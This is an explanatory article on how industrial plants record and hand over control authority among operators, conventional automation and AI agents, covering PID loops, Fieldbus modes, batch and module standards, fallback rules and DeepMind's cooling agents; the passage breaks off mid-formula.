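# Who is in control: authority states and handover between operators, automation and AI agents in industrial plants

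## What does it mean to be in control of an industrial process?

Process control is the branch of engineering that keeps the temperatures, pressures, flows and levels of a plant at chosen values. Refineries, chemical works, power stations, water treatment plants and large cooling systems all depend on it. Automatic controllers make most of the moment-to-moment adjustments, while people supervise from a control room and step in when they think the automation is doing the wrong thing. Companies and researchers have recently begun to give some supervisory decisions to AI agents. At any moment, a person, conventional automation or an AI agent may therefore be deciding what a particular valve does next. Control authority is the power to make that decision, and the control-authority state is the value that the control system stores to show who or what holds that power.

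### One vessel, one valve

In a simple industrial process, steam heats a tank of liquid that has to stay at 80 °C, and a valve determines how much steam gets through. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a US government reference on industrial control systems, gives the standard names for the parts. A sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the target of 80 °C, and calculates its output, a signal for the actuator, which here is the steam valve. When the valve lets in more steam, the liquid warms, the sensor registers the change, and the controller uses the new reading in its next calculation. This return of measurements to the controller is called feedback, and the whole arrangement is called a control loop.

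The calculation is usually simple. Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, a Honeywell paper from the early 2000s, put the share of basic controllers using one family of formulas, known as PID, at 97%. A common member of that family is

u = b + K·e + I

where u is the output, b is a fixed starting value, e is the error (setpoint minus measurement), K is the gain, and I is a running total that grows for as long as the error lasts. Suppose the tank cools to 78 °C and the gain is 3% of valve travel per degree. The middle term opens the valve by 6 percentage points at once. If the error stays at two degrees, the running total goes on opening the valve, by another 6 points every nine minutes if the controller has an integral time of nine minutes. Nobody has to tell the controller why the tank cooled.

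Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, simulated an acetone plant with a loop very like this one, in which steam controls the temperature at the bottom of a distillation column. The controller recalculates once a minute, ignores errors of up to 0.3 K and accepts setpoints only between 345 and 365 K (roughly 72 to 92 °C). When they disturbed the steam supply pressure for 40 minutes, the controlled temperatures deviated by at most 0.35 K and then recovered.

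Even this small loop has two values to decide, the setpoint and the output (the valve opening). In normal operation, the operator sets the setpoint to 80 °C and the controller sets the valve opening. If the operator sets the valve by hand instead, the screen still shows the temperature, but the controller no longer corrects it.

### The layers above the valve

A continuous plant has about 500 to 5,000 of these basic controllers, by Desborough and Miller's count. Some controllers send their output to another controller as its setpoint. For example, the tank's temperature controller might send a setpoint to a steam-flow controller, which then positions the valve.

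An override loop adds a second controller that can take over the same valve. Suppose that heating the tank also raises its pressure. A pressure controller can calculate its own steam-valve opening alongside the temperature controller, and a selector, a small piece of logic, passes the lower of the two figures to the valve. The temperature controller's figure is usually lower, so that controller sets the valve. As the pressure nears its limit, the pressure controller's figure drops below the temperature controller's, and the pressure controller takes over without any action by an operator.

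The same device can limit a person. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) gives the example of a gas well where the operator sets the feed valve by hand. Opening the valve too far may lower the well pressure below 170 bar and damage the reservoir, so a selector can override the operator's setting with that of a pressure controller. The operator can always close the valve further, but can open it further only until the well pressure reaches the limit, when the pressure controller takes control of the valve.

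Limits can also conflict. Another of Skogestad's cases is a cow barn with one fan, which should keep carbon dioxide below 1,000 ppm and the temperature above 5 °C. On a very cold day, it cannot do both. The selector nearest the fan then determines the fan speed, and in his design that selector protects air quality. Whoever arranged the selectors therefore decided in advance which limit would take priority.

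Advanced process control (APC) sits above these loops and coordinates many variables at once. It usually takes the form of model predictive control, software that forecasts how the process will respond over the coming minutes or hours and chooses the moves with the best forecast within the plant's limits. Desborough and Miller note that APC typically adjusts the setpoints of existing basic controllers. It rarely moves a valve directly, so on our tank it might change the setpoint from 80 °C to 77 °C and leave the loop below to adjust the steam. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a layer above APC that works out the most economical operating point, and a regulatory layer at the bottom that carries out decisions within seconds. Learned models can assist any of these layers, or replace the economic optimizer or the predictive controller.

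An AI agent that adjusts setpoints occupies roughly the same position as the predictive controller. The term "AI agent" covers two rather different things. A reinforcement-learning controller is a program that engineers train by trial and reward, often in simulation, to turn plant measurements directly into numerical adjustments. A language-model agent reads a written summary of the plant's condition and writes a diagnosis and a proposed action. It is slower than a reinforcement-learning controller, and its output may differ each time it receives the same input.

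One reason not to let language models control valves directly is that they are slow. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) placed language models above the conventional controllers of a simulated chemical plant, which recalculated every 36 seconds. The model made a decision when a new alarm occurred or at a check every two hours, but never more than once every fifteen minutes or twelve times in a 48-hour run.

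Operators can intervene at almost any layer of the control structure, not just the top. They can change the limits that a predictive controller works within, enter a new setpoint for a basic controller, or control the valve manually.

### Interlocks and the safety system

Interlocks are not part of this chain. An override loop reduces the steam by as much as the pressure requires and then releases the valve, whereas an interlock takes a fixed action at a fixed threshold. In Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, when the liquid level in the vessel at the base of the column falls too low, one of the eleven interlocks shuts off the steam and stops liquid leaving the vessel. It does this whether an operator, a controller or an agent was calling for steam, and it stays active after the level recovers until somebody requests a reset. Six of the eleven interlocks stop the whole plant.

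Plants put their most important interlocks in a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches. NIST explains that this system is often independent of the basic controls, so that a failure in them does not disable the protection. Older installations had no connection between the two, but some newer ones let the safety system send information to the control system.

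Vyas and Mercangöz record four successive values for every valve in their simulation: what the basic controller requests, what remains after any supervisory request, what remains after the interlocks, and what the equipment delivers. An interlock can still override an agent's accepted command at the third stage. Control authority is power over the command, and it does not guarantee that the equipment will carry the command out. For example, an interlock may command a vent to open fully while a fault holds it at a fifth of its capacity.

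### Authority belongs to each signal

An operator can control one part of a plant while the rest stays automatic, so people in a control room are using shorthand when they say "the plant is in automatic" or "the AI is running it". *Fixed-point Based Hierarchical MPC Control Design For a Cryogenic Refrigerator (2017)* studies a very-low-temperature cooling plant where the operator can take over a single setpoint or a single actuator, leaving everything else automatic. If the operator takes over a setpoint, the supervisory software treats that value as given and keeps calculating the best values for the rest. If the operator takes over an actuator, the controller that used to move it loses that one input, and the scheme treats the operator as one more subsystem acting on the plant.

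So a modest unit with four valves might look like this at ten in the morning:

| Valve | Who decides the setpoint | Who decides the valve position |
|---|---|---|
| Steam to the tank | AI agent | Temperature controller |
| Cooling water | Operator | Pressure controller |
| Product outlet | Predictive controller | Level controller |
| Feed | No setpoint in use | Operator |

The question of who is in control of this unit as a whole has four answers, or seven if we count setpoints and positions separately.

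### Advising, adjusting, moving, stopping

Authority also differs in kind, and the weakest kind is authority to advise. In November 2026, the German chemicals company Evonik described an example at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. AI models trained on more than a million simulated operating scenarios recommend efficient operating points on a dashboard, and the operator makes the final decision. Evonik reports that steam use per unit of product fell by about six percent in the first applications, so advice alone can save a good deal of money.

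Permission to change setpoints gives an agent more authority, though feedback control still acts between the agent and the equipment. Alhazmi's agent could move nine setpoints within bounds. It could also switch on control loops that engineers had prepared, including override loops, and run four approved procedures, such as a staged cut in production. When it switches on a loop, the agent uses its authority to hand a decision to other automation. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that keeping a setpoint within its permitted range does not guarantee that the process stays within safe limits as it moves there.

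Authority to move valves removes that buffer. Basic controllers always have this authority, and operators have it whenever they switch a loop to manual control. Neither Alhazmi nor Vyas and Mercangöz give it to their language models.

Authority to stop the plant is not at the top of this ladder. Alhazmi's agent could order a controlled shutdown but could not move a valve directly. Stop authority also differs from the rest because several parties can hold it at once, and any of them can use it alone. A steam valve can follow only one command at a time, so somebody has to choose between competing commands. An operator, an agent and a safety system can each safely have the power to shut down the same plant, although every extra holder adds a chance of a needless stop.

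Product announcements tend to obscure these distinctions. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a live proof of concept at Borouge's petrochemical site in Ruwais, United Arab Emirates, with a platform that makes both recommendations and automated decisions. The word "autonomous" in the headline does not specify which signals an agent may change.

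Government advice mainly distinguishes AI that advises from AI that acts. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries, urges caution with "active" AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It calls for a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation for every process that uses AI, and it concludes that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. That last rule is easier to apply to a trip system than to a setpoint, because a badly chosen setpoint can bring the plant close to a trip even if no one would call choosing it a safety decision.

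### What alarms and operators are for

An alarm alerts the operator that something has gone outside its expected range and may need a response. On the tank, a high-temperature alarm might sound at 88 °C and clear only below 86 °C, so that a reading hovering near the limit does not trigger it repeatedly. Engineers set the alarm limit short of the interlock threshold to give the operator time to act. Vyas and Mercangöz note that an alarm does not determine the corrective action and that acknowledging it changes nothing in the process. Alarms can also concern the control system itself. Desborough and Miller list frozen outputs and controllers in an unusual mode among the common alarms, along with high and low readings.

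Responding is one of the operator's many jobs. Desborough and Miller describe operators who spend the whole shift reacting to events and intervene hundreds of times by changing setpoints, moving valves by hand, switching controllers between automatic and manual, and changing the limits of a predictive controller. Much of this is routine. The work is harder when a pump fails or a feed changes and the automation can no longer compensate, because the operator then has to work out the cause from several alarms and choose a remedy before an interlock trips. Alhazmi observes that control-room operators still handle most such abnormal situations in continuous chemical plants.

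Desborough and Miller also describe a typical mix-up between shifts. A night operator is trying to maximize production, which cool night air makes easier, and changes one controller's gain to suit. Nobody tells the day operator, who is trying to save energy. The controller starts raising alarms because its measurement is changing too fast. The day operator acknowledges several of them and eventually switches the controller to manual. The swings die down, but the plant uses more energy than it should, and he spends the rest of the shift adjusting the valve himself when he should be doing other work. The engineer who investigates has to reconstruct the tuning change, the alarms, the interventions and each shift's goals.

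That story involves two people and one ordinary controller. If a predictive controller and an AI agent can also write setpoints, the tank's target may read 77 °C one morning when the operator remembers entering 80, and the number alone won't show who or what changed it. CISA asks plants to log an AI system under an identity distinct from those of users and machines, which would help the engineer trace the change afterwards. But an operator about to respond to a drifting temperature needs to know immediately who or what is in control.

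## How do control systems record whether automation or a person is in control?

Most control systems record who or what is in control as a mode, stored separately for each controller, so a plant with 2,000 basic controllers has at least 2,000 of these records. *Mode Structure* (Blevins, 2012) credits the definition of mode to ISA50, a standards committee of the instrumentation society ISA. Under that definition, a PID controller's mode determines where its setpoint and output each come from.

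FOUNDATION Fieldbus, a digital network that links sensors, valves and controllers, applies this definition in detail. It divides control into small programs called function blocks, each with its own mode. On the heated tank, one block would read the temperature, a second would do the PID calculation and a third would send the result to the valve. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), an instrument maker's manual, lists eight modes for the PID block. Simpler blocks have fewer modes. For example, a block that reads an on-off signal in Yokogawa's *YVP20S User Manual* has only automatic, manual and out of service.

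### The eight modes

| Mode | Who or what sets the setpoint | Who or what sets the output |
|---|---|---|
| Out of service (O/S) | Nobody; the block does not run | Nobody; the output carries a "bad" status |
| Initialization manual (IMan) | Not in use; stays put or follows the measurement | The next block downstream, whose value the output copies |
| Local override (LO) | Not in use; stays put or follows the measurement | A tracking signal, for example from an interlock |
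| Manual (Man) | Not in use; stays put or follows the measurement | The operator |
| Automatic (Auto) | The operator | The block's own calculation |
| Cascade (Cas) | Another function block | The block's own calculation |
| Remote cascade (RCas) | A host computer | The block's own calculation |
| Remote output (ROut) | Not in use; stays put or follows the measurement | A host computer |

A host computer here is any machine running supervisory software above the field devices, such as a predictive controller.

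"Automatic" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. The block calculates the valve opening in automatic, cascade and remote cascade, but of these modes, only automatic uses a setpoint from the operator. Someone who says a loop "isn't in automatic" may therefore mean that a person has taken over the valve or that a computer has taken over the setpoint.

Manual and out of service are also easy to confuse, since the calculation stops in both. According to Inst Tools' *FF Function block Modes* (2019), they differ in the status sent with the output. A block in manual sends its value with a "good" status, and the downstream blocks keep operating normally. A block that is out of service sends a "bad" status, which usually makes the downstream blocks switch to manual. A technician checking a transmitter's calibration would normally choose out of service, so that no controller acts on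 the test readings.

In local override, an outside signal sets the output directly. This differs from an operator override, which normally appears in the record as manual, and from an override loop, in which a second controller competes for the valve. The configuration determines whether the operator can overrule the outside signal. With Rosemount's "Track in Manual" option off, the operator can take the output back by switching the block to manual, but with the option on, the signal continues to set the output even in manual.

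### Target, actual, permitted and normal

Fieldbus stores four mode fields for each block because a single value could not show whether the block is in the mode somebody requested. The OPC Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for exchanging industrial data, defines the same four for devices in general. In its *BlockType*, the target mode is the desired one, and the actual mode is the current one. The permitted modes are those the application allows, and the normal mode is the one the block should be in under normal operating conditions. The actual mode is always a single value, but each of the others can be a list.

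FieldComm Group's *Field Device Integration (FDI)* (2019), a specification from the body responsible for fieldbus, matches each fieldbus field to its OPC counterpart. Other vendors' software can then read a block's mode without handling fieldbus directly. But the OPC definition makes all four fields optional, so a program that reads modes from many kinds of equipment must work with devices that provide only some of them.

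Operators can write to the target field but not to the actual field. NI's *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)*, a reference from the company formerly known as National Instruments, treats the actual mode as a function of two things:

actual mode = f(target mode, current conditions)

Those conditions include the quality of the block's inputs and the state of the blocks around it. *Permitted and Actual Mode* (Blevins, 2012) likewise describes a block that determines from its inputs and the state of the whole application whether it can achieve the target mode.

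NI's documents differ on who sets the permitted and normal fields. A support page says the device manufacturer defines them, but the parameter reference lists both as writable and suggests that a plant operator could use the permitted field to rule out certain modes. The second account fits the OPC definition better, because a manufacturer can't know the requirements of each application. The normal field doesn't affect the block's behavior. It records how the loop usually runs, for people and other software to read.

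When the target and actual modes differ, something has prevented the block from carrying out a request, or hasn't yet let it. Nobody can request initialization manual or local override, because NI excludes both from the valid targets. If either appears as the actual mode, there is always a gap. The normal mode adds a second comparison:

| Target | Actual | Normal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
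| Cascade | Cascade | Cascade | The loop is running as planned |
| Cascade | Automatic | Cascade | Somebody requested cascade, and the block cannot enter it |
| Automatic | Local override | Automatic | An interlock or another tracking signal is setting the output |
| Manual | Manual | Cascade | An operator took over, or the block changed its own target after a fault |

The last row shows why a matching target and actual mode can mislead. When the measurement goes bad, Rosemount's PID block drops to manual. By default the target stays at automatic, so the two modes visibly differ. But engineers can select an option that changes the target to manual as well, which keeps the loop from returning to automatic by itself when the measurement recovers. The two modes then match, and they no longer show that an operator had wanted automatic control.

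The target field can also include an earlier target stored by the block, which Yokogawa's manual and NI's reference both describe as a "retained" target. If an operator takes over a loop from a host computer, the field may still contain remote cascade alongside the request for manual, and the block can keep its setpoint matched to the host's value while the operator has control. Software that expects a single mode in this field will misread it.

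### A request for cascade that fails

Suppose that the tank's steam-flow controller is in automatic, and the operator has set it to 400 kg an hour. At ten o'clock the operator selects cascade, so that the temperature controller will supply the flow setpoint from now on. A minute later the steam-flow block shows:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Target | Cascade |
| Actual | Automatic |
| Permitted | Out of service, manual, automatic, cascade |
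| Normal | Cascade |
| Error field (BLOCK_ERR) | 0x0004, Link Configuration Error |

Cascade is on the permitted list, so the request was allowed. The actual mode is automatic, so the operator's 400 kg an hour is still the setpoint. If the tank cools, the temperature controller can't increase the steam flow, but an operator who looked only at the target mode would think it could. NI defines error 0x0004 as a misconfigured connection between this block and another. The fault is probably in the link that should carry the temperature controller's output to the steam-flow block.

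The temperature block's actual mode should also differ from its target. The target is automatic, but the actual mode is initialization manual because the block's path to the valve is incomplete. One bad link therefore produces two abnormal modes, and the more alarming one may appear on the block that has no fault.

Each error has its own bit in the field, so several can appear together. A value of 0x0084, for instance, combines the link error (0x0004) with an input failure (0x0080).

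An engineer who finds no error in a block's BLOCK_ERR field still has to check its inputs. NI's support page suggests first checking that somebody has downloaded the configuration to the device, then looking at BLOCK_ERR, which "often identifies the problem". For a block that won't enter cascade, Rosemount's troubleshooting table points to the status of the cascade input. "Not Connected" means nobody has configured the link. "Bad" or "Not Invited" means the link exists but the upstream block is at fault.

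Once the engineer repairs the link, the block can enter cascade without another request, because the target still holds the first one. This is convenient if the repair is finished at five past ten, but by three in the afternoon a different operator may be on duty and not know that the request is still pending.

### Tracing control back through the blocks

Even a correct mode describes only one block. Suppose the repaired loop is running in cascade and the operator switches the temperature block to manual. The operator now enters that block's output by hand, and this output is the setpoint for steam flow. A person is therefore choosing the steam flow, even though the steam-flow block is still in cascade, its target and actual modes match, and it shows no error. The steam-flow block uses this setpoint like any other because a value from a block in manual has a good status.

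To find out who is in control, an engineer has to start at the valve and work backwards. If the block that drives the valve is in manual, the operator sets its output. If it is in automatic, the operator sets its setpoint. If it is in cascade, another block supplies the setpoint, and the engineer checks that block's mode in the same way, continuing until the trace reaches an operator, a host computer or a fault.

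Some blocks can warn downstream blocks that a value may not reflect the process. Rosemount's input selector, which chooses among several signals, has an option that marks its output "uncertain" whenever it is in manual, but this mark does not identify the person who entered the value.

### Batches, packaging machines and modules

Fieldbus modes suit a process that runs continuously. A batch process makes a limited quantity by following a recipe, such as filling a tank, heating it to 80 °C, holding it there for half an hour and draining it. A person or the automation must also decide when to move to the next step.

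ISA's *Batch Control* (1995), the first part of the ISA-88 standard, lists example modes in a table and shows example states in a diagram. A mode determines how a procedure advances, and a state describes its current condition, such as running or held. The modes are only examples, so suppliers can choose their own. The later edition, ISA's *Batch Control* (2010), likewise places its reference state model in an annex for information only.

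Sepasoft's *Controlling Batch Runs* describes the modes of one commercial batch program. In auto, the software runs the whole sequence. In semi-auto, it runs each phase and checks whether the conditions for the next have been met, but waits for the operator to respond before continuing. In manual, the operator controls the commands. These modes are separate from those of the lower-level control loops, so a temperature controller can keep holding 80 °C in automatic while a semi-auto batch waits for permission to drain the tank. Sepasoft's command for changing the mode has a place for the name of whoever changed it, which the four fieldbus fields lack.

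PackML, a standard for packaging machines that grew out of ISA-88, distinguishes modes from states more sharply. OPC Foundation's *Standard Modes* defines a mode as a set of available states and commands that determine the machine's strategy. Modes include producing, maintenance, cleaning, calibration and manual. A machine in producing mode can be in the SUSPENDED state, which means that an external condition, such as an empty conveyor, has stopped it. Maintenance mode does not include the SUSPENDED or COMPLETE states.

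Most PackML modes describe the purpose of a machine's operation but do not specify who is in control. A machine in producing mode could be following its own program, an operator's commands or both. PackML has up to 17 states, and Schneider Electric's *Operation Modes* describes software that lets engineers choose which states each mode includes and in which states the mode may change. For example, they might allow a change from producing to maintenance only after the machine has stopped. Such limits protect people and products from a switch at the wrong moment.

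The Module Type Package (MTP) is a standard for plants built from self-contained modules. *Semantic model for the description of energy data* (2024) explains that each module offers services, such as mixing, heating or filling, and comes with a file that describes them. A higher-level control system imports the file and can then run the services. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *MTP Specification* (2026), now in version 2.0, covers these services in a separate part.

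A software library for building such modules, from the German automation company Beckhoff, keeps two records that fieldbus would combine in one. The first, *Operation Mode*, records whether the module accepts switching commands from nobody ("offline"), a person ("operator") or its program ("automatic"). The second, *Source Mode*, records whether a value such as a setpoint comes from the program ("internal") or a person ("manual"). An operator can therefore start a heater whose target temperature comes from the program, and the program can start and stop a heater whose target temperature was entered by a person.

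The two records also have different rules for resolving conflicts. If operator and automatic control of commands are requested together, the operator gets control. If internal and manual values are requested together, the program's internal value is used instead of the person's manual one.

Beckhoff adds a further setting that determines whose requests to change the mode take effect. The module's program controls this setting. When it is 1, the program can change the mode but an operator can't. Permission to take control is therefore separate from control itself, and an operator who sees only "automatic" on a display can't tell whether the button beside it will work.

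These differences matter when a plant combines several schemes. The process-industry association NAMUR addressed one such combination in *State Model Alignment of ISA 88 and Module Type Package* (2024), a position paper on matching the states and commands of batch systems to those of modules. The word "manual" alone has at least four meanings:

| Scheme | What the record covers | Meaning of "manual" |
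|---|---|---|
| FOUNDATION Fieldbus | One function block | The operator sets the output |
| Sepasoft's batch program | A batch procedure | The operator controls the commands |
| PackML | A whole machine | The machine has a different set of states, for example for troubleshooting |
| Beckhoff's source mode | One value in a module | A person enters the value, though the program may still do the switching |

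### Where an AI agent fits

None of these schemes has a mode called "AI". In fieldbus, an agent that adjusts setpoints fits most naturally as a host computer in remote cascade. It writes a target to the block's remote input, and the block calculates the output as usual. The block also reports the setpoint it is using after any limits and ramps. If the agent writes 95 °C and the limit is 85 °C, it can read back that the block is using 85 °C.

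Setpoint limits may not apply by default when the setpoint comes from a source other than the operator. NI's blocks have an option called "Obey SP Limits if Cas or RCas", which keeps such a setpoint within the configured range. An engineer who connects an agent without selecting this option may wrongly assume that the operator's limits also apply to the agent.

Remote output mode would let the agent control the valve directly. NI warns that on an output block this mode bypasses the limits on the setpoint and its rate of change. A plant that wants to keep an agent from controlling valves directly, as Alhazmi and Vyas and Mercangöz did, can leave remote output off the list of permitted modes.

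Letting the agent type into the ordinary setpoint field, as an operator would, is the worst arrangement for record-keeping. The block stays in automatic mode, which by definition uses a local setpoint, normally the operator's, so the mode would not show whether the agent or a person entered 77 °C.

Remote cascade avoids that confusion but introduces another, because it identifies a host computer and not the program running on it. Suppose that the host runs both an AI agent and a conventional predictive controller, which serves as fallback control. A separate enable switch, a simple on-off value, can determine which of them writes the setpoint. Both records are then necessary:

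| Enable switch for the agent | Actual mode of the temperature block | Who or what sets the temperature setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| On | Remote cascade | AI agent |
| Off | Remote cascade | Predictive controller |
| On | Automatic | Operator |
| On | Manual | Nobody; the operator sets the output directly |

The agent is in control of the setpoint only if the switch is on *and* the actual mode is remote cascade. A green light labelled "AI enabled" shows only that the switch is on, so it can stay lit while an operator is running the loop by hand.

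In remote cascade, the host must refresh the block's setpoint regularly. If it goes too long without doing so, the block switches to another mode. A language-model agent such as Alhazmi's may update the setpoint too rarely, so an ordinary program would have to repeat the last setpoint until the agent sends a new one. The repeated setpoint shows that the program is working, but the agent could have failed ten minutes earlier. A useful record would therefore also include the time of the agent's last decision.

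Beckhoff's *Service Mode* calls a module's mode automatic-internal when the module's own program supplies the values, and automatic-external when a control system outside the module does. An AI agent would fit under automatic-external. However, the same page describes external values as ones written manually. The label shows how a value reached the module, and a person, a conventional optimizer and an AI agent could all use the same route.

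### Levels of automation

People often describe automated systems by level instead. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in a 1978 study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. In its commonly quoted form, the computer at level 4 suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts, then informs the person. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed rating a system separately for gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. By that method, Evonik's advisory models would score high on analysis and low on action.

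A level describes how a system divides work when it operates as designed. It is useful for comparing products or deciding how much testing a product needs, but it doesn't change when an operator takes over. Suppose an operator at a cooling plant with a level 7 agent switches the main chilled-water valve to manual because a sensor looks wrong. The operator now controls the valve, but the agent is still a level 7 design.

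The distinction weakens when operators can change the division of work while the plant is running. Switching Sepasoft's batch program from auto to semi-auto makes a procedure wait for a person's approval at each transition instead of advancing by itself, which is roughly the difference between levels 7 and 5. An AI agent could likewise let operators choose whether it acts by itself or asks first. The plant would then have to record the current choice as a mode, because operators could no longer tell from the level in the product's specification whether the next setpoint change will wait for approval.

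## Why is automation sometimes not in control?

A controller's mode can show that automation is not in control of a loop, but it usually doesn't show why. The heated tank's temperature controller might be in manual because an operator is testing the steam valve, because the temperature sensor has failed, or because somebody forgot to switch the controller back to automatic after last week's repair. The reason affects who should restore automatic control, and when. An operator can end a valve test whenever they want, but nobody should put the controller back in automatic while its sensor is faulty.

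The reasons fall into eight groups, according to what triggers them. The table gives typical arrangements, though plants differ.

| Trigger | What detects it | What takes over | Who or what restores automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator override | A person's judgment | The operator or fallback control | Usually the operator |
| Constraint violation | Software that compares measurements with limits | Fallback control | An operator or an automatic check, depending on the site |
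| No permissible action found | The agent's search comes back empty | Fallback control | Depends on the site; engineers may have to correct the limits first |
| Bad or missing data | A signal's status or a plausibility check | The operator, with the output left where it was | The controller itself or the operator, depending on its settings |
| Lost communication | A timer that runs from the last update | A lower mode of the same controller | The controller itself or the operator, depending on its settings |
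| Interlock or shutdown | Fixed logic | A preset output | Often a person, who resets the interlock once the danger has passed |
| Maintenance | The technician or operator who plans the work | Local control, or nobody if the block is out of service | The technician or operator |
| Start-up conditions not yet met | Checks on the equipment and on downstream blocks | The equipment stays off, or the output follows the next block downstream | Often the controller itself, once the conditions are met |

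One fault can activate several of these triggers. If a flow meter fails, an agent may lack the data to choose an action, and fallback control then takes over. An engineer who sees only that the agent produced no action could spend a long time looking for a software bug.

### Failed signals and lost links

If the tank's temperature sensor fails and its signal jumps to the top of the range, the controller will respond as if the tank were overheating and shut off the steam, while the real temperature falls. Control Global's *A complex DCS quandary* describes the same danger in a loop that controls fuel. Many transmitters send their measurement as a current of 4 to 20 milliamps, so the control system can treat a current far enough outside that range as a bad signal and put the loop in manual. The valve then normally stays where it was. The operator has control authority over it, whether or not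 they have noticed the change.

The loop may also return to automatic on its own. In *pid block bad pv status*, a thread on a forum for users of Emerson's control systems, one user describes a loop that drops to manual whenever its measurement turns bad and returns to automatic when the signal recovers. The user wanted it to stay in automatic throughout, but the settings recommended in the documentation had not kept it there. An automatic return is convenient after a dropout of a few seconds but riskier after the operator has spent an hour adjusting the valve by hand.

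A bad setpoint from another controller needs a different response, because the measurement is still usable. The block can switch from cascade to automatic and keep controlling with a setpoint from the operator. Yokogawa calls this auto fallback. Its manual gives a bad *measurement* as the trigger, but that is probably a misprint, since the option that enables the fallback refers to the cascade input. The manual for a similar GE device gives the cascade setpoint as the trigger.

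If a host computer, such as one running an AI agent, fails to refresh its setpoint before a timer runs out, Yokogawa's block marks the setpoint as bad and sheds to a lower mode. An engineer chooses in advance which mode that is and whether the host can regain control without a new request:

| Setting | Actual mode after the failure | Target mode after the failure | When the host's updates resume |
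|---|---|---|---|
| Shed to Auto, normal return | Automatic | Remote cascade | The host can regain control by itself |
| Shed to Auto, no return | Automatic | Automatic | Somebody must request remote cascade again |
| Shed to Manual, normal return | Manual | Remote cascade | The host can regain control by itself |
| Shed to Manual, no return | Manual | Manual | Somebody must request remote cascade again |

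With a normal return, control of the setpoint could switch back and forth between the agent and the operator for hours if the network link is unreliable. "No return" prevents this, but a ten-second interruption at night may then leave the agent without control until someone notices in the morning.

A contributor to *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, another thread on the Emerson forum, says that a block sheds only if its timer is set above zero and the host's value hasn't changed within that time. If the block does test for a change, an agent that correctly leaves a setpoint at 77 °C for an hour could lose control even though nothing has failed. Anyone connecting an agent should check whether any new message resets the timer or only a changed value does.

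### Interlocks, maintenance and starting up

When an interlock drives a valve to a preset position through the tracking input, the PID block's error field shows "Local override" for as long as tracking is active, according to ManualsOnline's *PID Function Block*. This gives some indication of the cause, but an engineer still has to find out which interlock supplied the signal.

Logic for motors and on-off valves often distinguishes between several conditions that could all look like "won't start" to an operator. In *Force Setpoint with EDC in Cascade Mode*, a user quotes Emerson's documentation for a block that accepts a certain command only if no shutdown is active, no interlock is active and the permissive conditions are satisfied. A permissive is a condition that must be met before equipment can start, such as enough liquid in a tank before its pump may run. An unmet permissive is routine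 during start-up, and the operator can wait for the tank to fill, but an active shutdown needs to be investigated.

Cascaded loops have to start in order from the valve upwards, so a temperature controller stays in initialization manual until the block below it is in cascade. Some devices won't enter cascade unless automatic is also on their list of permitted modes, according to Emerson's documentation, quoted in *FF AO in Out of Service and PID in IMAN*. An engineer who removed automatic from that list to stop operators using it could therefore prevent the whole loop from starting.

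The same mode can also indicate a fault. Yokogawa lists a bad read-back signal from the downstream block as a cause of initialization manual. An operator can reasonably expect to see this mode during startup, but once the plant is running normally, it probably means something has broken.

Maintenance is the easiest reason to identify, if someone records it. It may affect a single block or a whole plant. For example, an operator may switch off an agent while a crew replaces a pump.

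### From Google's data centers to two commercial buildings

The best-documented AI agent with explicit rules for losing control runs building cooling, and its design goes back to Google's data centers. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for operators to enter themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators found this too much work and asked for the same savings without it. The next version controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and sent its chosen action to the data center, where the local control system checked it against its own limits.

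Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Five concern taking control away from the AI: continuous monitoring for violated limits, automatic failover if a limit is violated, a smooth transfer, the existing rules as a backup, and a human override that takes precedence over any AI action. The other three are a double check on each action, constant communication between the cloud and the plant, and rejection of actions in which the AI has low confidence.

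*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials of the approach at two sites with less predictable demand: a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. DeepMind and Google ran the trials with Trane, which supplied the building management system, the software that controls the cooling equipment.

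Each site had a chiller plant, which cools water and circulates it through the buildings. A set of fixed rules called the sequence of operations normally determines which machines run and what setpoints they receive. In the trials, a reinforcement-learning agent called BCOOLER made those decisions instead, operating at a level above the equipment's own controllers. At one site it chose twelve values, including the water temperature for each of three chillers and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use.

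BCOOLER's learned model looked only fifteen minutes ahead, but chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so the researchers wrote separate rules to choose how many chillers to run. Conventional logic therefore made one of the agent's most important decisions even when BCOOLER had control authority.

The agent made a decision every five minutes and had about one minute to calculate it. It had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on its observations. Action constraints limit what the agent may request, such as a chiller setpoint of no more than 42°F, so the agent can guarantee that it will obey them. Observation constraints limit later sensor readings, such as a water temperature that must stay at or below 45°F for the next fifteen minutes, so the agent can only predict whether it will meet them.

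At each decision, BCOOLER first generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed the action constraints. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and the constrained sensor readings for each combination. For an upper limit u, the agent kept a combination only if

μ + α·σ ≤ u

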